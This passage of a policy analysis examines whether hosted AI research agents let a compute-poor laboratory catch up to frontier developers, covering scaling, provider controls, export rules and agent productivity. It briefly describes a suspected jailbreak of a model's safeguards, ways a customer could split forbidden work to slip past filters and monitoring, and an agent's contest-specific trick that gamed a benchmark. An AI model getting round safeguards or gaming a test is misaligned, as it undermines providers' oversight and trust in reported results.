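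Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the improvements they considered between 2012 and 2023 produced a total gain of 3,360-fold at the largest budgets, or about 2.1-fold a year. For a tiny training run of 10^16 operations, the total is only about 20-fold, or roughly 1.3-fold a year. At 1.3-fold a year, a follower would need nearly 60 percent of the original training compute to match a two-year-old model, compared with 44 percent at the 1.5-fold rate that Cunningham and colleagues give.

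The figure for large budgets is very uncertain because it comes from extrapolating the curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from about 500-fold to 36,000-fold. Even 500-fold is far above 20-fold, so the conclusion that large budgets gained more still holds.

A recipient with 2,000 chips would work at a scale far above 10^16 operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is plausible for an Nvidia H100, a one-day trial on 16 chips uses about 5.5 × 10^20 operations, and a 90-day training run on the whole cluster uses about 6 × 10^24. If the agents found a method that only matched the old one in trials, but whose advantage grew with compute as quickly as the Transformer's did, it would be more than ten times as efficient in the recipient's final run. The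 recipient would probably discard it after the trials.

Results from small models have misled researchers before. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more text. Later researchers found that the rule was distorted, partly because the test models were small, and a 2022 rule known as Chinchilla replaced it. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the two rules are about equally efficient in the range that Kaplan tested, but Chinchilla is 3.7 times as efficient at a 2023 compute budget. A laboratory confined to Kaplan's range would have had little reason to switch.

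Large developers also need less skill to recognize a good method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a badly built Transformer, which would still clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. At a small scale, the old method's careful tuning can hide the new one's advantage. Agents could tune the new method just as carefully, but this would take more trials.

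The agents could also look for methods whose advantage grows with scale. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight older Nvidia chips, enough to show the Transformer's steeper scaling curve. But they already knew which design had proved better and could start from published settings. They note that researchers took many years to work out how best to scale Transformers.

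Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, offers evidence that developers can produce many innovations with few chips. He cataloged 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. Developers could have produced half of them with no more than eight H100s, and the example laboratory has 250 times as many chips. But this count gives a small tweak the same weight as the Transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

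Cunningham and colleagues' more hopeful explanation is that methods favored large scale because growing compute gave developers an incentive to look for such methods. Developers that expected to stay short of compute would have had no reason to look for them and no way to confirm that they worked. Academic laboratories already develop some methods for small runs, but how much these methods could achieve is unknown. A recipient that took this route would also have to invent more of its own methods, because it would benefit less from copying the leaders, whose methods suit large runs.

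### Limits on dividing the work

Even with enough chips for every trial, 5,000 agents might not make progress 100 times as fast as 50 researchers. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, because a second team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing.

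In his model, the useful amount of research input is the smaller of two quantities: the raw input, such as the number of researchers, and the amount that existing tools can divide into separate tasks, coordinate and recombine. The second quantity depends on what he calls parallelization technology, such as Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many AI agents. These tools can keep up when labor grows slowly, but not when a contract multiplies a laboratory's labor by 100 overnight.

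Some of the limit comes from experiments that must run in order. If a new method needs ten rounds of trials, each lasting a week and depending on the last, it takes ten weeks whether 50 agents work on it or 5,000. More agents can pursue more methods at once, but only if the cluster can run the extra experiments.

Coordination is another limit. Agents that run on the same model tend to share its biases, so thousands of them may propose similar ideas. In other ways, they are easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. Trammell thinks replacing people with AI could bring a large but limited one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

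He describes three possible outcomes once AI automates research. If parallelization technology improves as quickly as research input grows, the standard prediction of explosive progress holds. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion takes longer. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. He emphasizes that researchers have barely studied which case applies.

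METR's test of agents on the NanoGPT contest provides a little evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but gained almost nothing beyond the low thousands of dollars per run. The agents had ample compute for such a small model, so the plateau looks more like a shortage of good ideas than of compute, although the spending curve comes from a single run.

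These limits reduce what a recipient gains from 5,000 agents, but also what a leading laboratory gains from running even more.

### The final training run

The recipient has to train a full-sized model to benefit from most improvements in pre-training. At the speed assumed above, its 2,000 chips perform about 7 × 10^22 operations a day. Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms refer to a proposal that puts the largest training runs today at about 10^26 operations. One such run would occupy the whole cluster for about four years. An algorithm ten times as efficient would cut this to under five months, but the cluster couldn't run any trials during that time, so most of the agents would have nothing to test.

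The leaders would keep increasing the compute they use for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. If capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, a recipient whose cluster stays the same size has to make up for this growth with better algorithms. In a year when the leaders' algorithms become three times as efficient, the recipient's would have to become 12 to 15 times as efficient to keep the gap from widening.

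That gap may matter less over time if extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief on work by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, presents a model in which even the companies that scale fastest could end up with little or no advantage on prominent measures of capability, as low-budget, or "meek", AI models catch up.

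This result depends on algorithmic improvements reaching everyone. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds that scale-dependent progress would not change the result, but that leaders could considerably slow how fast the meek models catch up by keeping their methods secret. The meek models still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared, but a recipient that wants to match the leaders within a few years has less reason for optimism.

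### Chips for serving users

After training its model, a laboratory needs chips to run it for customers, and the number depends on how much they use it. If one chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, supplying 10 million people with 10,000 tokens a day each would take about 1,160 chips, before allowing for busy hours. A coding agent can use far more tokens than a person chatting, and serving 100,000 users of such agents at a million tokens a day each would take the same number of chips. With those chips serving users, the laboratory could run only 52 trials a day instead of 125.

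Some ways of saving training compute make this problem worse. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Those models also take much more compute to run, so a recipient that relied on this method would need fewer chips for training but more to serve each user.

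A shortage of chips for serving can also slow later research. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, better AI earns more money, which pays for more compute and so leads to better AI. A company that can't serve many customers has less revenue to spend on compute, though under strict export controls it might not be able to buy advanced chips with extra revenue anyway. Serving capacity matters much less to a state that wants a model for a few hundred analysts or scientists.

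### Gains without a frontier-scale run

Making the model run more efficiently would ease the shortage directly. If the agents halved the compute needed per token, the laboratory could serve the same users with about 580 chips and run 88 trials a day instead of 52. They could measure most of these improvements in short tests on a few chips, without training a new model. They would still have to check that the faster model gives equally good answers.

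Agents could also get more out of an existing model. One researcher Forethought interviewed mentioned prompting and scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work, as ways to do this. The researcher also said that fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model for a particular purpose, uses little compute and is limited more by talent. A recipient could therefore have its agents adapt a freely available model into many specialized ones, such as ones for chip design or translating a local language. For a company that sells a few specialized services, this might be worth more than a general model slightly closer to the frontier.

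The starting model limits how far reinforcement learning can go. Forethought's notes cite several studies in which reinforcement learning on small models stopped improving performance at a much lower level than on larger models with more training. To go much further, a recipient would need a stronger base model, which it would have to train itself or wait for another developer to release.

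## The view that the provider's control matters more than the recipient's compute

On a third view of hosted agents, the recipient's dependence on the provider matters more than the size of its own cluster. The example laboratory owns its 2,000 chips, but it has its 5,000 agents only as long as the provider serves them. The provider can measure and read the agents' work, refuse some kinds of work and end the service, so it could keep a recipient from catching up even if the recipient had enough chips. Unlike a shortage of chips, this safeguard works only if the provider notices a problem and acts on it.

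Proposals to offer states AI access in exchange for restraint also depend on the provider's control over that access. The threat to withdraw access deters a state only if the provider can carry it out and the state would lose something it values.

How much a recipient would lose if the provider cut off its agents depends on how well labor replaces compute. By Forethought's formula, losing the agents would slow the laboratory to between a quarter and a tenth of its pace. The threat of a cutoff is most powerful if the optimists are right that labor replaces compute well. Otherwise, the recipient has less to lose, but it was also less likely to catch up.

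### Limiting the amount of labor

Every request to a hosted agent passes through the provider's servers. The provider can count the tokens, cap the number of agents that run at once and charge more for heavy use. It can also give a foreign customer an older model than the one its own researchers use.

A cap has to be strict to slow a recipient much. If the provider cuts the laboratory's labor from 100 times its original level to 10 times, then at ρ = −0.2 progress slows from 6 times the original pace to 2.8 times. A 90 percent cut in labor therefore reduces the pace by only about half.

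Caps also work poorly if the recipient has several accounts or several suppliers. A laboratory could hire 1,000 agents from each of five providers, and no provider would see the total. To enforce a common limit, the providers would have to compare customer records, but they are competitors and may have promised customers confidentiality.

The drawback for the recipient is that another company sets the price and quality of most of its research labor. The recipient could protect itself by keeping enough of its own engineers to carry on alone, but it would then lose part of the saving that made hosted agents attractive.

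### Watching the work

The provider can estimate how large the recipient's trials are, and roughly how many chips they occupy, from the code, plans and measurements the recipient sends. A sudden increase might mean that the recipient has obtained more chips or is preparing a large training run, which would be useful to know under an agreement that forbids such runs.

However, the provider sees only what the recipient sends. A laboratory could use agents for hundreds of small trials and have its own staff carry out the final training run. The provider would then see how the method developed but not the run that concerned it most.

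Monitoring also requires the provider to keep records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a policy of keeping customer data from one model, Claude Fable 5, for 30 days so that the company can study and block attempts to get around its safeguards. Anthropic says the policy hurts it with customers. A research program may last for months, so a provider would have to keep records for longer than 30 days to follow one from beginning to end.

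Those records would worry a recipient more than an ordinary customer, because the provider is probably a competitor in AI research. If the agents discover a better optimizer for the laboratory, the provider also has the code and the test results. A contract can forbid the provider from using them, but the recipient would have trouble proving a breach. A state would also have to consider that the provider's government might demand the records. Technical protections that hid the work from the provider would solve this problem but also prevent the monitoring.

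### Refusing some tasks

A provider can train its model to refuse certain requests and add separate filters that block them. Anthropic does this for cybersecurity in Fable 5. The company says that it, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organizations spent thousands of hours in total testing the safeguards before launch. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it tries to make them narrow or expensive and watches for the ones that succeed.

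Restricting AI research by task would be harder, because permitted and forbidden projects can require the same code. A test of an optimizer looks much the same whether the laboratory wants a small translation model or a rival to the provider's best system. The provider could allow work on fine-tuning and running models efficiently but refuse work on pre-training. The recipient could then break a pre-training project into steps that look like ordinary programming, and a filter that blocked all those steps would make the agents useless for the permitted work too. Anthropic acknowledges that many users found its safeguards too broad even in cybersecurity, where the line between permitted and forbidden work is clearer.

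A dispute about one such ambiguous request led to the most dramatic use of a provider's control so far. By Anthropic's account, the suspected jailbreak was essentially a request for Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

### The suspension of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, in an export control directive, to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

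The government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. This account comes from a company defending its product, and the government's evidence is not public.

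The government granted exemptions on June 26. On June 30, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in a blog post by the software developer Willison, 2026). Accounts differ on how completely the government released Mythos 5, but the announcement does not distinguish between the two models.

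The episode supports the third view in one important respect, because a provider can cut off foreign users within hours, without needing their cooperation or sending anyone to their data centers. No government could take back exported chips that quickly.

The directive also exposed a weakness, since Anthropic could not comply by cutting off foreigners alone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls the directive an escalation in its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and advises AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls to assess users' nationality. A government will hesitate to threaten a cutoff that would also shut out its own citizens. This problem is smaller for a contract with one foreign laboratory, because the provider knows which accounts belong to the laboratory and can close them without affecting anyone else.

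The episode showed that a recipient can lose service even if it has behaved well. Foreign customers lost access to both models because of a dispute between Anthropic and its own government. Anthropic obeyed the order even though it disagreed with it, so a recipient depends on the goodwill of both the provider and the provider's government.

A suspension that brief would do little damage to a laboratory with a long queue. In the example laboratory, the trials left over from a single day's proposals would keep the cluster busy for 39 days, about twice as long as the suspension. The 50 researchers would, however, have to interpret the results themselves, as they did before they had agents. The trials would also become less useful over time because no agent would redesign the later ones in light of the earlier results.

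### Terms of access

Providers also control access through their terms of service. Some, such as Anthropic, ban use in China, and American developers commonly forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones.

A strict ban on building competing models would rule out much of what the example laboratory wants its agents to do. A contract for hosted research agents would need to waive the ban or say which models count as competitors. It might, for example, allow work on models trained with less than a certain amount of compute. But algorithmic progress steadily reduces the compute needed for a given capability, so the provider would have to lower the limit every year to keep the same protection.

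The grey market in China shows how far a provider's terms can fall short in practice. A reseller's account may look like that of one busy customer when hundreds of engineers are using it from a country the provider does not serve. The provider can close the account if it finds out, but the engineers can move to another reseller. Buying 5,000 agents this way would be riskier, because such heavy use is easier to notice and a laboratory that relied on it could lose most of its labor without warning.

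### The remote access rule

The United States also limits how foreign companies use American chips remotely. Under earlier controls, companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they appeared free to rent them in data centers elsewhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), said it designed its remote access rule to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around those controls. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

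The main provision requires a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the center gives covered companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is the department's measure of a chip's computing power, and the aggregate is the sum over all the chips. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so National Law Review (2026) calculates that 758 of them exceed the threshold. For the newer B300, 223 are enough. Covered companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China, Russia, Iran or 19 other countries under a US arms embargo.

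If the example laboratory were Chinese, it could rent 757 H100s at a data center with no other covered customers and stay just below the threshold. This would raise its trials from 125 to 172 a day. A separate 2023 control might still apply. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS now reads that control as covering a company that uses more than half of a data center's computing capacity.

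A data center operator also needs a license if it starts providing access above the threshold with chips it already has. Centers that provided such access before the rule have 90 days from November 19, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Suppliers must find out who their customers' customers are, and if a data center refuses to give enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation. The rule exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content.

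Another provision requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet a monthly reporting requirement. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and other penalties.

Lawyers doubt whether BIS has the authority for all of this. The bureau concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity is not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and confirmed that position in 2014. It later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its powers to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore considers the rule's legal basis unclear. BIS avoids part of the problem by treating a change in how a data center uses its chips as a "transfer"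 of those chips, which it has the power to regulate.

The bureau also says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023 and that companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. The rule is open for public comment until January 19, 2027, so its terms may change.

### Whether hosted agents count as access to compute

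The remote access rule could cover hosted agents as well as rented chips, but WilmerHale points out that it does not define "remote access". The firm says the term generally refers to using the computing power of chips in another company's data center, typically by renting capacity.

Several firms read the rule more broadly than that. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) interprets it as requiring a license for remote access used to train or supply models for covered entities. WilmerHale thinks it applies when a data center serves a permitted customer that may train or provide models for a covered company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the control covers indirect access through an intermediary.

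Under these readings, a provider that rented chips in Japan and used them to run agents for a Chinese laboratory could trigger the license requirement, even though the laboratory never controlled the chips. The readings come from lawyers advising clients to be careful, and BIS could take a narrower position.

The threshold would also be difficult to apply to agents. A renter reserves a fixed number of chips, but a provider's customers share chips from one moment to the next. If each H100 could run ten agents at once, the laboratory's 5,000 agents would occupy 500 chips and stay below the threshold. At five agents per chip, they would occupy 1,000 and exceed it. A faster model or a change in the agents' workload could therefore move the same contract across the threshold.

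The location of the chips probably matters more. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar position BIS has long held on software, that no export occurs when a foreigner uses a program on an American server, provided the user cannot download it and receives no code, license key or controlled technology. The firm thinks the new rule narrows the bureau's earlier position without completely overturning it.

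The condition about code is ambiguous for research agents, since code is most of what they produce. It presumably refers to the hosted program's own code, which the recipient never gets. But an agent could write something subject to export controls, such as certain chip designs, and sending that abroad might require a license no matter where the agent ran.

The table applies the lawyers' readings to five cases. It covers only the new data center control.

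| Arrangement | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Japan | License needed |
| A Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Japan, at a center with no other covered customers | Below the threshold, though the 2023 control may apply |
| A Chinese company uses agents that occupy 1,000 H100s in Japan | License probably needed, on the broader reading |
| A Chinese company uses agents that run in the United States | Outside the rule |
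| A Brazilian company with no covered parent or clients uses agents anywhere | Outside the rule |

Brazil now needs American approval for many imports of advanced chips, but the data center control doesn't restrict the Brazilian company's use of hosted agents. As a side effect, the two provisions together make it easier for such a recipient to use foreign-hosted agents than to obtain foreign compute.

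On the third view, the exclusion of American data centers could be an advantage, although it looks like a loophole if the aim is to deny China computing power. A foreign laboratory whose agents run in the United States is within reach of American courts and intelligence agencies, and Carnegie judges that this is why Chinese companies prefer to rent elsewhere. The government also does not need this rule to stop foreign use of a model, as it showed with the June directive five months earlier.

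Earlier US guidance focused on training. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarizes a May 2025 policy statement that treated supplying chips or services to rental data centers as a warning sign if they would be used to train models for Chinese companies, out of concern that those models could serve weapons programs or military intelligence. Such guidance fits poorly when an agent on rented chips designs a training method that a laboratory then runs on its own chips, because no model is trained on the rented ones.

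### Other suppliers

A provider has little control over a recipient that can easily replace it. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers could still use its older models and those of other companies. A laboratory that switched its agents to a slightly weaker model would lose only some quality and the time needed to adapt its software. Every capable provider would have to refuse to serve the laboratory to cut it off from hosted labor altogether.

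The US government could order all American providers to stop. Chinese providers are not subject to its orders, but Beijing is developing its own controls. In October 2026, it proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, the restrictions would apply to transferring the technology or installing it on servers abroad, but not to foreigners who use Chinese models through APIs, websites or apps.

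If the final rules follow this explanation, a recipient that lost its American agents could still rent Chinese ones, but it might have more trouble obtaining Chinese models to run on its own chips. According to the same account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, so Beijing appears to want to supervise such releases rather than end them. In any case, a recipient would keep the models it had already downloaded.

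Beijing distinguishes between using a service and receiving the technology, and BIS has traditionally drawn a similar distinction for hosted software. Under both approaches, the supplying country can stop the service later.

### What the recipient keeps after a cut-off

Ending the service stops the hosted agents' work, but the laboratory keeps the progress it has already made. If the agents make its research four times as fast and the provider ends the service after a year, the laboratory keeps as much progress as it would have made alone in four years. If the provider ends the service after three months, the laboratory keeps only one year's worth. The provider's control is therefore much more useful if the provider detects a problem early.

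If the provider cuts off access, the laboratory keeps the faster code, which by itself allows 250 trials a day. All the savings together could allow about 780. The savings from stopping bad runs and preventing failures depend partly on agents that watch each run and repair faults as they appear. The laboratory could keep some of these savings by having the agents write simple monitoring programs while it still has access.

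Methods are even harder to take away. Once the laboratory knows that an optimizer halves the compute it needs, it can use that optimizer to train every later model. Training data and environments with automatic checks also remain usable without the agents that wrote them. The laboratory also keeps any model it has trained, and a model good enough to do research can replace part of the lost labor.

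The laboratory may find all this difficult to maintain. Fifty researchers would inherit code written by 5,000 agents, much of which no person had read closely. When the cluster got new chips or a new version of its basic software, the researchers would have to update programs they did not fully understand. A careful recipient would ask its agents for documentation and tests from the beginning, and have its staff practice working without the agents.

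The laboratory would also fall behind the leaders. If their algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the laboratory returns to its old pace, the methods it kept will soon be ordinary. A cut-off can therefore restore a leader's advantage over time, unless the recipient already has what it wanted. If a state wants one particular military or scientific system, a cut-off after it has trained the model comes too late.

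### Distillation

The most valuable thing a recipient could keep is a copy of the agents' skill. It could make an approximate copy through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Research agents' outputs could include designs, working code and records of how an agent found and corrected an error. A recipient that routinely saved its agents' work would already have much of this material, and could decide to train on it after the service ended.

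In 2026, American developers accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models, which Beijing denies. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because much of the evidence is in the developers' account records. It is also hard to tell how much any distillation contributed. A laboratory that trains on another model's outputs also uses its own data and methods, and the finished model does not show how much of its ability came from each.

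A provider can defend itself by limiting the volume of requests, looking for patterns that suggest someone is collecting training data, and withholding the model's intermediate reasoning. These measures work less well against a customer with 5,000 research agents than against an ordinary account. That customer pays for heavy use, and research normally involves a long sequence of varied technical problems. Hiding the reasoning would also make it harder for the recipient's staff to check the agents' conclusions.

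Distillation weakens the provider's control because it gives the recipient a model that the provider cannot shut off. But this model is usually weaker than the provider's in at least some respects, and the recipient has to run it on its own chips, which leaves fewer for experiments.

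## How much research the agents do and how much computing they use

The value of hosting depends on how much useful research the agents do and on how many chips the recipient would need to run similar agents at home. Both changed quickly in 2026. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which use agents in their own research and sell them.

### Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous fall. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks its agents completed and to sort them by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in over half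 of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organization. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than the people. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

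Most of what the agents wrote in January was code. By August, they were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. Attendance fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The agents' help with troubleshooting could be worth even more to a small laboratory with few infrastructure specialists.

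Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development at each level of a scale developed by Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale as running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" the work. In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the work, over 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none reached AL5. Raj reports that Claude led under 1 percent in February, while CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports 1 percent in March.

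Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so if Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the 26 percent is too high. The index measures who does the work, but a company could automate a lot of routine work without making discoveries much faster.

Estimates of the actual speed-up are lower and less certain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive, a figure Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. When Anthropic asked staff whether the model, with three months of work on its supporting software, could replace an entry-level researcher, only 4 of 18 said yes.

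### Agents working alone

A common measure of an agent's ability is its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. A time horizon does not include how much computing the agent's experiments use, which matters a great deal to a recipient with few chips.

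METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible, and compared how much improvement a laboratory gets from spending the same sum on an agent or on a person. Agents do better on small budgets because they find the easy improvements quickly. People overtake them as budgets grow, and METR calls the budget at which this happens the agent's expenditure horizon.

METR estimates that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labor, to achieve a 1 percent speed-up. On that estimate, Claude Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300, GPT-5.5 had one of $2,300, and two older models had none.

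The figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120 if a person could achieve a 1 percent speed-up for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it took $10,000. The agent's improvement would be about 1.5 percent either way, so the uncertainty is about how impressive that improvement is.

METR explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. If agents can reach only the lower branches, a second agent on the same tree finds little that the first one missed. A recipient would therefore get more from its agents by having each do a few thousand dollars' worth of work on a different problem than by putting thousands of them on the same problem.

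The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made and judged about 70 percent of the ideas good enough to accept. Those ideas accounted for roughly 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favorite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying its own timing logs. One rejected change froze part of the model just before it reached the target, a trick too specific to this contest to be useful elsewhere. A recipient would need someone with similar judgment to decide which of its agents' improvements to keep.

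Newer models are better at this kind of work. On OpenAI's NanoGPT evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, scored 9.69 percent, compared with 2.65 percent for GPT-5.5. On an evaluation based on debugging real research systems, Sol scored 68.3 percent, compared with 50 percent for GPT-5.5. These scores can't be converted into expenditure horizons because OpenAI's tests may differ from METR's, but METR's results probably understate the ability of the agents a recipient could now hire.

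Agents have found more open-ended research harder. In two case studies from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected the results. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they suggest that a recipient could receive a lot of working code and still lack a sound answer to its research question.

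### The staff a recipient still needs

At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. A recipient's staff would have to do the same. They would also have to explain their cluster and earlier work to the agents, and check that the conclusions follow from the experiments.

Suppose each of the example laboratory's 5,000 agents completes one task of four to eight hours in every eight-hour shift, and half of these tasks need one intervention. Each of the laboratory's 50 researchers would have to intervene 50 times per shift, which would take more than eight hours at ten minutes per intervention. Agents often finish a task faster than a person would, so the real number of interventions could be higher.

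If the 5,000 agents ran around the clock, they would do 300 agent-workdays for each researcher's workday, almost 100 times OpenAI's ratio of 3.1. At OpenAI's ratio, 50 researchers would direct only about 52 agents running continuously. OpenAI's heaviest users direct far more agents than its average employee, and better agents will need less help. Even so, a contract for 5,000 agents would require the laboratory to organize research in a way that no leading developer has shown to work.

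The tasks that agents can't do also limit how much labor they add. In his model, Tadepalli treats research as many different tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. If agents are plentiful, people concentrate on the tasks that only they can do, and total research capacity is:

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, X is the amount of AI labor, L is the number of researchers, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, which makes the tasks complements. The table applies the formula to 50 researchers and 5,000 agents, assuming each agent equals one researcher on the tasks it can do. It shows capacity as a multiple of what the 50 researchers could do alone.

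| Share of tasks agents can do | Capacity with 5,000 agents | Capacity with unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 70% | 16 | 22 |
| 90% | 68 | 366 |

If agents can do half the tasks, the 100-fold increase in labor that 5,000 agents seem to offer shrinks to about 5.5-fold. In Forethought's formula, with the same stock of chips, this would make progress a little over twice as fast, rather than four to ten times as fast. Nobody has measured the share of tasks that agents can do in this sense. Anthropic's 26 percent is not a direct estimate, because people still supervise that work and Claude also contributes to most of the rest.

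At 50 percent, doubling the number of agents to 10,000 raises capacity only from 5.5 to 5.6. A better model or a few more good researchers would help the laboratory much more than a larger contract.

### How developers divide their research compute

How many chips hosting frees depends on how a developer divides its compute between agents, experiments and final training runs.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 percent of its research compute for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments. Experiments here include any training that did not directly affect the weights of a released model. In a March 2026 analysis, also for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu found similar ratios at Chinese companies. If the example laboratory divided its cluster this way, it would use an average of 200 chips for final runs and 1,800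 for experiments, so agents run on the same cluster would mostly displace experiments.

The 2024 split predates the large-scale use of research agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to inference, though they think inference spending is probably still low compared with spending on salaries and experiments.

The best-known figure on the subject comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which reports that the share of the company's research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. OpenAI did not give the share itself, but it must have started at 1 percent or less, since a share can't exceed 100 percent. Agents could therefore be a minor use of compute, if the share grew from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, or the largest one, if it grew from 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

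OpenAI also reported that agents' token use within the company grew about 22-fold over the same period, much less than their share of compute did. Newer models may use more compute per token, or the two figures may cover different groups of employees. In either case, token counts alone are a poor guide to how much compute agents use.

Anthropic's figures on safety research give a rough upper limit on the share of its research compute that goes to AI-driven research. CNA reports that in a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, while the figure for research carried out by AI was 12 percent. If both figures count compute in the same way, AI-driven research used at most about half of the total, because 12 percent of any larger share would exceed the 6 percent that went to safety overall. The actual share could be far lower, and it may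 include experiments that agents ran, which would not move to the provider if it hosted the agents.

For agents working alone, METR's speedrun tests imply that tokens made up only 10 to 30 percent of the cost of most runs, and experiments made up the rest. Token prices include the provider's profit, so tokens probably accounted for an even smaller share of the computing. A more efficient agent would run fewer experiments, which would raise the share of compute spent on inference and make hosting more useful.

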